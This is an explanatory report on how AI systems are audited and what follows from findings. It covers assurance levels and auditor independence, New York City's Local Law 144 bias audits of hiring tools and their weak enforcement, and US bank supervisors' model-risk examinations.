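# How AI systems are audited, and what happens after an audit finds a problem

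## What an AI audit is and how a finding can lead to a consequence

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated criterion, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The criterion may be a law, a technical standard or a promise the company has made. Auditing is routine in finance, food safety and public administration but recent in AI, where what happens after an audit is less settled than how to do one. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also looked at audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They found that audits were seldom followed by a recall, redesign or policy change.

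### How an audit differs from an evaluation, an inspection and a certificate

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. A laboratory that reports only that a model answers 71 per cent of medical questions correctly has evaluated the model but not audited it, because nobody has stated what score the model needed to pass.

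Researchers disagree about what an audit needs beyond measurement. *Auditing of AI* (2024), a review article, starts from the broadest definition, an independent examination made in order to express an opinion. Birhane and colleagues count an examination as an audit only if it has an identified target, stated expectations and the aim of holding somebody to account, so they left out papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a survey of audit tools, found many tools for evaluating systems, but these were often not enough to help auditors hold anyone accountable.

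An inspection is an examination by a public authority using legal powers, such as the power to demand documents or enter premises. An inspector who compares a system with a rule and reports the result is also auditing it. Inspections are distinct because the company cannot decline them.

In certification, a certifier declares after an audit that a product or organisation met a standard, and customers see the resulting certificate. This standing attestation holds until it lapses or the certifier withdraws it. Certifiers also have to be checked, and in Britain the national accreditation body, UKAS, accredits firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Any standing attestation can become outdated because AI developers change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

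### Who audits, what they examine and what they can see

A company's own staff can audit its systems if they are separate enough from the team that built the systems. A customer can audit a supplier, as a bank might before buying a scoring model. The company can hire a third party, or an authority can do the audit itself. Outsiders can also audit a system without being invited. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, give the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which examined COMPAS, a tool that the US justice system used to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias against defendants of colour.

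Verma and colleagues use "internal" for a company's own audit team, while Birhane and colleagues use it for any auditor with a contract with the audited company, including a hired outside firm. The broader usage is awkward, but it draws attention to a trade-off. A contract gives the auditor access, but it also gives the client some influence over the auditor. Uninvited auditors are free of that influence, but they struggle to get data and may face retaliation when they publish.

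An audit can examine a system's outputs, the documents and data behind it, or the company's management process, including who approves a release, who can stop one, and what happens after an incident. The choice limits what the auditor can conclude. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that correctly assess what they examined but still lead to wrong conclusions about the company. This can happen when the auditor tests the flagship product but not a riskier internal model, or when the company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool after the auditor has tested one configuration.

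Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as its intermediate reasoning or the raw scores from which it picks an answer. White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data. An auditor may also see board minutes, incident reports and records of computing use, or interview staff, without any access to the model. Researchers are studying how much access an audit needs.

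Companies resist deep access because it exposes trade secrets and personal data. Auditors can partly address this by working on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Another partial solution is the framework in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), which uses zero-knowledge proofs to let a company prove that a computation was correct without revealing the model or the data. Such a proof can establish that an approved model produced a particular decision, but the auditor must still judge whether the decision was lawful.

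### Assurance and independence

The assurance level is how confident an auditor claims to be. Auditors in other industries offer either "limited" assurance or "reasonable" assurance, which is higher but not absolute. An auditor giving limited assurance typically writes that they found no evidence of a problem in a few weeks of testing, while one giving more assurance can write that the team reran the company's own tests and confirmed the results. Brundage and colleagues extend the scale to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the companies with the most capable models. They say their cost figures are very uncertain.

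| Level | Typical engagement | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety documents, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud; problems in systems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
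| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable within months. So for now, even a careful audit may rest partly on trusting the company not to lie, which readers of audit reports tend to miss. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" to describe how the public thinks an audit rules out fraud when the profession promises much less.

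A high assurance level means little if the auditor has a reason to be lenient. When the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor that writes a harsh report may lose the next contract, and that risk can bias it even unconsciously. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose collapses showed what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Even a non-profit that takes no fee from an AI company may need the company's goodwill to get access to its next model.

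The proposed remedies include publishing the financial ties, imposing waiting periods before people move between auditor and client, and having insurers, regulators or an industry levy pay for audits instead of the client. There is little evidence on these alternatives, and an experiment on pollution auditors in India is one of the few exceptions. Government auditors take no money from the client, but governments have trouble hiring and keeping people who understand the newest models. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour private auditors under public supervision. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, which readers may consider when weighing this conclusion.

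### The steps from a criterion to a repair

For an audit to change anything, it must use a criterion and evidence to reach a finding. Someone must be entitled to receive that finding, someone must have the power or incentive to act on it, and someone must check that the problem was fixed.

Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications, and state law requires each group's approval rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. An auditor runs 10,000 past applications through the model, which approves 60 per cent of the men and 42 per cent of the women. Dividing 42 by 60 gives an impact ratio of 0.70, below the required 0.80. The auditor records the shortfall as a finding and sends it to the state's banking regulator, which orders the lender to correct the model within 90 days. A new test shows approval rates of 60 per cent for men and 51 per cent for women, a ratio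 of 0.85, and the regulator closes the case.

Without the criterion, the lender can call 0.70 normal for the industry. Without evidence, perhaps because the lender never recorded applicants' sex, the auditor cannot calculate the ratio. An auditor with good data can still fail to produce a finding, say by reporting only the model's average accuracy across all applicants. If nobody outside the lender has a right to the report, it may go no further than the compliance department. A regulator that cannot give orders can write a letter, but the lender may ignore it unless its customers or investors care. If nobody repeats the test, the lender can announce that it has retrained the model even if the new version scores only 0.72.

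These failures compound. If each of the six steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a quarter of problems would end in a confirmed repair (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, similarly models the process as a chain of states with some probability of passing from each to the next. He makes the update to the AI system a separate state after the sanction, because he reasons that the purpose of punishing past behaviour is to improve future behaviour.

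Even when every step is in place, an audit can mislead if its criterion is weak. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, discusses "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. The repeat test can also mislead if it examines a different system from the one customers use. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, when it emerged that the carmaker's software behaved differently in tests than on the road.

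### What can follow from a finding

A fine punishes past conduct. It may push a company to repair the system, but paying it does not fix the problem. A remediation order addresses the problem directly because it is a binding instruction to correct, restrict, withdraw or delete a system. Its effectiveness depends heavily on someone checking afterwards that the order was followed.

Under a disclosure duty, the company must publish the audit result or send it to an authority, and the pressure then comes from whoever reads it. A company can also agree to publication. In 2020 outside researchers audited pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for employers, and Kun presents the case as accountability done well. The researchers checked, among other things, whether pymetrics had correctly implemented its own test for unequal selection rates. The agreement gave pymetrics 30 days to fix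 any problem before the researchers made it public. The company passed, with stated qualifications. Publication was the only sanction, so pymetrics had a reason to fix problems quickly but no duty to do so. The lack of such a duty is common, and *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) observes that even the audits that made headlines relied on companies choosing to act, out of goodwill or to keep the public's trust.

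Losing a certificate or contract puts commercial pressure on a company, and the pressure is greater the more the company needs the customer. Kun compares AI companies with makers of networking equipment, who submit to outside testing because nobody buys a WiFi hotspot that fails to connect to some devices. He thinks neither buyers nor laws yet pressure AI companies as reliably.

An audit report can also become evidence in court. A claimant can use it to show that the company knew of a fault. A company can also use a favourable audit to show that it took reasonable care, which is the use Brundage and colleagues stress. Without such evidence, a lawsuit can take a very long time. The school district of Houston, Texas, rated its teachers with a proprietary algorithm and used the ratings to help decide dismissals and pay rises, though neither the teachers nor the district could learn how the software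 produced the ratings. The teachers won in court, and the district stopped using the algorithm, about a decade after introducing it.

### Whether an audit without sanctions holds anyone to account

Much of the writing on AI audits takes its idea of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the loan example, the lender is the actor, the regulator is the forum, and the auditor supplies the facts. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the idea to machine learning and proposes that the forum also include people whom a system has wrongfully harmed, with a right to demand explanations.

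For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely providing information because consequences are possible, whether or not anyone imposes them. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because the term also covers rewards, bad publicity and the work of ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The consequences may also come from a different body than the one that did the examining. For example, a national audit office may expose waste, and parliament may then put pressure on the minister. Bovens does not consider publishing information enough for accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it.

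Lindberg, also a political scientist, requires only a right to punish a failure to inform or to justify in *Accountability* (2009). A right to punish the conduct itself gives the forum extra leverage, but accountability can exist without it. Kun sounds stricter ("If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability") but accepts either kind of sanction. A few scholars don't require sanctions at all, including Smulovitz and Peruzzotti, who study pressure from citizens and the media. Lindberg objects that officials would then account for themselves only as far as they liked.

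The dispute affects which audit laws count as accountability. A law might fine a company for failing to commission an audit but attach no penalty to a bad result. Lindberg could call that accountability if the company also had to answer to somebody for what the audit shows. It would meet Bovens's definition if a forum also judged the result and that judgement could harm the company, even if only its reputation. The law could meet either definition without the lender having to change its model, so the people the model turned down might find both definitions unsatisfactory.

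*Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022), a review by the World Bank's Global Partnership for Social Accountability, examined 35 cases and found limited evidence that sanctions were the key to change. It identified several routes to change, including lawsuits, the threat of formal punishment, and naming and shaming. The cases come from civic campaigns, so the findings may not apply to AI companies. Interviews in *No One to Blame* (2026), a study closer to the subject, suggest that enforcing consequences is the critical bottleneck once someone has diagnosed a failure of accountability. The study also warns that relying heavily on punishment can discourage companies from engaging early, and notes that commercial secrecy obstructs public scrutiny, although bodies with the power to compel disclosure can still act.

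## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. The city enacted the law in late 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after postponing the date twice. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool beforehand, but they do not have to act on a bad result.

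### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates, if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined this condition in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets it only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other evidence. The law does not cover a program that only transcribes interviews.

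Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the software as well as on what the software does. If two companies bought the same CV screener, the law would cover one that based its decisions on the score alone, but not one that weighed the score equally with an interview and a reference. Each employer judges for itself whether it is covered, and Wright and colleagues point out that the law contains no formal way to challenge that judgement.

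New York's law makes employers and employment agencies responsible for auditing hiring tools, whereas the UK data protection regulator has audited the tools' makers directly. In *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*, the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the employer is responsible for the audit even when a vendor supplies the tool. The city has authority over local employers but not over software companies based elsewhere. Making employers responsible complicates the audit, because they and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's model and training data.

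The employer hires the auditor. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and during the audit must not be employed by the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor may still want to please a paying client.

### How the auditor calculates the impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. A group's impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 200 of the men and 100 of the women. The selection rates are 40 per cent and 25 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 25/40, or 0.625.

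Many tools give each candidate a score, and the employer decides how high a score is enough. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants, and divides it by the highest group's rate. In an example in DCWP's rule, an employer uses software to score applicants for "culture fit". The software scores 54.3 per cent of 92 men and 44.7 per cent of 76 women above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82.

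Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticise the median-based measure in *Auditing the Audits* because employers seldom use the median to choose people. If 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, women reach the interview at a quarter of the men's rate.

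The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of the two, so a full audit contains 23 ratios. Some groups can be very small. In another of DCWP's examples, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

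The audit data should normally come from real use of the tool. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records, and an employer can rely on an audit of pooled records if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain where the data came from. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules largely leave open how the auditor gains access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can also exclude data from certain periods if the summary discloses this.

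### What follows from a low ratio

US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and the ratio of 0.625 in the example above falls below that threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces much of federal workplace civil rights law, calls this four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio above or below 0.8 does not by itself establish whether unlawful discrimination occurred.

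Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no threshold, and neither the law nor DCWP's rule specifies what an employer should do about a low ratio. DCWP's "culture fit" example of a proper audit shows a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women and ends with the table of results.

Before using the tool, the employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the rates and ratios. It must keep this information online for at least six months after it last uses the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify candidates who live in the city. The notice can go on the careers page, in a job advertisement, or in a letter or email. According to Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, the notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess, and if a candidate asks in writing,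 the employer must say within 30 days what type of data the tool collects.

The ten-day notice requirement protects candidates less than it appears to. Crowell & Moring explains that one notice on a website also covers jobs advertised later, so someone who applies on the day a vacancy appears may have had no warning. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process or an accommodation. DCWP's rule requires the notice to explain how to make such a request, but the employer does not have to offer an alternative process unless another law requires one.

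An employer that skips the audit, the summary or the notice risks a civil penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Wright and colleagues. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) gives the range in DCWP's penalty schedule as $375 to $1,500 per violation. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. A single violation penalized at the top rate every day for a year would cost $547,500. Job seekers cannot sue under the law.

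An employer therefore complies even if it publishes a ratio of 0.625, and can be fined for never posting its summary even if its ratio is 0.95. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency's page on the law, invites complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice. In slides for a roundtable with auditors, DCWP directed candidates who think a tool discriminated to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which can investigate under a different law.

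The law sets no pass mark, but its supporters expected publication of audit results to discourage the use of biased tools. Applicants could avoid employers that used them, and a poor ratio might draw the EEOC's attention or lead to a private lawsuit. But the threat of a lawsuit also gives employers a reason not to publish. Wright and colleagues suggest that a company's lawyers may consider a city fine less risky than giving evidence to a claimant. The threat of federal action may also have weakened. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact protections, the part of civil rights law that covers practices with unequal effects.

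### The search for posted audits

In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then verified the students' findings. Only 18 employers (5 per cent) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3 per cent) had posted a notice. Eleven had posted both.

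The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used automated tools, while others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition, or posted the report where the students could not find it. Because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart, the researchers could confirm compliance but not violations, a problem they call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs.

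The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers send only to applicants. Even so, the study is fairly strong evidence that an ordinary job seeker would seldom find an audit, because the students were trained to search and still often gave up after clicking through more than a dozen pages.

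Some employers probably paid for audits and then withheld them. Wright and colleagues cite interviews from a companion study in which people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who declined to post the audit of a covered tool. Of the 386 impact ratios that employers did publish, only nine were below the rule's 0.8 threshold. One employer had removed its report before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer may have removed the report because it stopped using the tool, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

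### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and containing 116 separate audits, each for a particular tool and position. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. According to an industry report, over 98 per cent of those companies used applicant-tracking software, though the law would not cover all such software.

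In this larger collection, 53 per cent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. One low ratio among 23 is enough to put an audit in this group, so the result conflicts less with the earlier study than it appears to. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Some may reflect chance in small groups, as with the 17 Native American women in DCWP's example.

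Missing data made the results harder to interpret. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires the auditor to state how many people were left out for this reason, but not to estimate how including them might change the result.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing applicants could make. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x further applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x). The rate is lowest if all x applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them. If another 100 applicants did not state their sex in the example of 500 men and 400 women, the women's rate could be as low as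 100/500 (20 per cent) or as high as 200/500 (40 per cent). The men's rate is 40 per cent, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.00.

The researchers applied this method to the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Either way, a reported ratio of 0.85 is much less reassuring when the auditor does not know the race of half the applicants.

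About 16 per cent of the audit reports used test data, including one in which a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Such an audit cannot show how the tool treats real people. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Several employers also appeared to post identical results for the same vendor's tool. This may have been lawful, since the city allows employers to pool data, but readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the results.

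Also, the researchers could find a 2024 repeat of the yearly audit for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Employers and auditors sometimes posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the previous year's results, and the city keeps no central archive. Some of the missing 2024 audits may exist but not have been found. In other cases, the employer may have stopped using the tool.

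### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (2024-N-6). The fullest secondary account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but two law firms' accounts agree with theirs on the main points.

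The state auditors interviewed staff at DCWP, at the city's technology office and at its Commission on Human Rights, and reviewed DCWP's procedures. They also called 311, the city's general helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the test calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

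The state auditors then repeated one of DCWP's own checks. The agency had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits, drawing on lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The violations were not proven, and some companies may have had more than one, but the gap suggests that DCWP's reviewers missed problems. They had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

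All 32 companies had published something, so the exercise could not show how many others should have published an audit but had not. Timko and Schmidt report that the state auditors also looked for leads in EEOC cases and in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency. DCWP did not routinely check these sources.

DCWP's leaders had already explained why they did so little. In June 2025, then-commissioner Mayuga told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described an "education-first approach" and said there had been few complaints. In September 2024, *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) had reported that the city had received none.

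In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP again cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That argument is less convincing because the agency had not been looking for evidence. Rejected applicants rarely know that software assessed them, and most of those who called about it might never have reached the right office.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, help from the technology office, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the state auditors had found, though it might review some of them.

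The agency seems to have had the legal power to do more. The Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely tried it. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Wright and colleagues, however, wrote in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively.

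### Enforcement in 2026

In 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as DCWP's commissioner. Hiring tools were not the first priority; Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early executive orders on hidden fees and on subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

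Later in the year the agency paid more attention to AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the strategy Levine set out in the autumn emphasised enforcing existing laws. By November, WilmerHale was reporting that the agency had a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a focus on algorithmic decisions. The firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacted them.

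DCWP has pursued large penalties in other employment cases. In 2026, it announced that a lawsuit over illegal fees charged to job seekers had cost CMP Employment Agency about $2.27 million in penalties and about $980,000 in repayments to consumers. As far as is publicly known, DCWP had not fined anyone under Local Law 144 by early December 2026. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described tighter enforcement as something that could follow if DCWP carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

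The City Council has not added a passing score or a requirement to fix a tool. *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit rules for employers.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, but Cunningham and Witt do not mention a required yearly audit there. Connecticut based parts of a new law on New York's, but from October 2027 it will require more detailed notices instead of an audit. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test without requiring them to publish the results.

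## US bank supervisors' examinations of models

US banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to flag suspicious card payments and to estimate how much they could lose in a recession. As part of ordinary bank supervision, government examiners review how banks manage these models. Unlike New York's consumer agency, they do not wait for complaints. They can demand internal documents. They examine each bank at least every 12 to 18 months, and they work year-round at the largest banks.

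Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most other state-chartered banks. State agencies also examine the banks they charter, which make up about 79 per cent of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

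### The guidance in force in late 2026

Current practice goes back to SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. It concerned "model risk", the danger of losses from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Earlier publications had concentrated on validation, and the Federal Reserve added model development, use and governance. The central idea was "effective challenge", which meant that objective experts should criticise each model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Under the guidance, these experts should generally be people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in its approval.

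On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is looser, though it keeps effective challenge and the main parts of validation. SR 11-7 applied to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to the bank's size and use of models, while the agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Validators still need enough independence to be objective, but the agencies now give more weight to the rigour of a review than to the validators' place in the organisation.

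Under the new guidance, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to what banking law calls an unsafe or unsound practice. SR 11-7 was not formally binding either, but banks treated it as binding. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that Congress's audit office had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule. The OCC announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the agency's examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

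SR 26-2 covers conventional machine learning, such as a typical credit-scoring model, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The American Banker article accepts that the old framework did not fit these systems but criticises the agencies for removing it without replacing it. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations.

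In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. It calls these "super intelligence", following a recent executive order that applies the term to AI in general. Examiners are to focus more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The framework covers areas including permitted uses, human approval, testing and internal audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework contains no enforceable requirements. The state supervisors' umbrella group had published its own examination questions and risk tiers in September.

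### How each layer should handle a wrong prediction

Suppose a bank has made 20,000 personal loans of $10,000 each. Its model predicted that 600 borrowers (3 per cent) would default within a year, but 1,000 (5 per cent) did. If the bank loses 60 per cent of the value of each defaulted loan, its losses are $6 million instead of the predicted $3.6 million.

The bank should already have the model in an inventory that records its purpose, owner and known limits. In this case, the entry shows that the developers built the model for the bank's branch customers. Validators would normally have reviewed the model before its first use, checking its conceptual soundness by examining the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. After launch, the bank monitors whether the model still works as products, customers and the economy change.

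The gap appears in outcomes analysis, the guidance's term for comparing predictions with results. A validator should first check whether chance could explain it. If borrowers defaulted independently of each other, the number of defaults among 20,000 loans would usually fall within about 50 of the expected 600, so 1,000 is far outside that range. With only 100 loans, five or more defaults would occur about 18 per cent of the time even if the model were right. Real defaults are not independent, because a recession hits many borrowers at once, so the validator also has to check whether a downturn explains the gap.

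Next, the validator splits the loans by where they came from. Of 16,000 branch customers, 480 defaulted, or 3 per cent, as the model predicted. Of 4,000 people who applied through a new website, 520 defaulted, or 13 per cent. The model was built for branch customers, but the bank has also been using it on online applicants. The guidance leaves the choice of response to the bank. Raising every prediction from 3 to 5 per cent would correct the average but make the model wrong for both groups. A better response would be to restrict automatic approvals on the website, add a temporary adjustment to the predicted losses there, and rebuild the model with data on online borrowers.

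Internal auditors generally examine whether the process worked, rather than repeating this analysis. They check who approved using the model on the website, whether anyone analysed the new use first, and who received the monitoring reports. If a report had shown high online defaults six months earlier and nobody had acted, the auditors' finding would concern management more than the model.

The supervisor's examiners can read the bank's model inventory, validation reports and internal audits, and test some of the work themselves. They also consider whether the bank has set aside enough money for losses and whether a flaw found in one model also affects others. This lets a small team cover a bank with hundreds of models, but the team depends on the quality of the bank's own checks.

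### From a confidential finding to a public order

The main formal finding is a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a confidential notice to the bank's board and management that they must correct a problem. The OCC's manual for examiners, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), requires each MRA to describe one concern, its cause, its likely consequences, the correction expected, and management's commitment to a timetable and a responsible person. Before closing the MRA, examiners must confirm that the bank has made the correction and that it works.

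The OCC and the FDIC have made matters requiring attention (MRAs) harder to issue. Under their joint rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force since 2 November, examiners can issue one only for an actual violation of banking law or for an imprudent practice that has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm to the bank or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted a similar standard through guidance.

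In the example, the unexpected loss is $2.4 million. At a bank with $50 billion in assets, that would probably be too little for an MRA, and the examiner could only make a non-binding "supervisory observation". The same model error on $20 billion of similar loans would produce an unexpected loss of $240 million, and the case for an MRA would be much stronger. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) reports that the states have not changed their approach, so a state examiner might write a formal finding in both cases.

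A model that harms customers without threatening the bank can still lead to an MRA if it breaks a banking law. The agencies intend to issue MRAs on this basis only for "substantive" violations, such as those that form a pattern or have more than a minimal effect on customers. Other authorities can act against lenders too, as Massachusetts did when it reached a settlement with a student lender over the lender's AI.

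The table shows the usual order of escalation at the OCC, though the agency can skip steps.

| Step | What it means for the bank | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | No duty to act; examiners may not track the response | Normally only executives |
| Matter requiring attention | Must correct the problem; examiners check the result | Board and management |
| Lower rating | May lose permission for some activities or faster approvals | Board and management |
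| Memorandum of understanding | Agrees to a list of corrections | Usually not the public |
| Cease-and-desist order (a "consent order" if the bank agrees to it) | Must comply; a federal court can enforce it | Generally the public |
| Fine | Pays a penalty, for example for breaching an order | Generally the public |

Examiners have some influence through ratings even where they cannot issue an MRA. They grade a bank's management, capital and other areas from 1 (best) to 5, and they can take observations into account when they do. They cannot turn an observation into an MRA merely because the bank ignored it.

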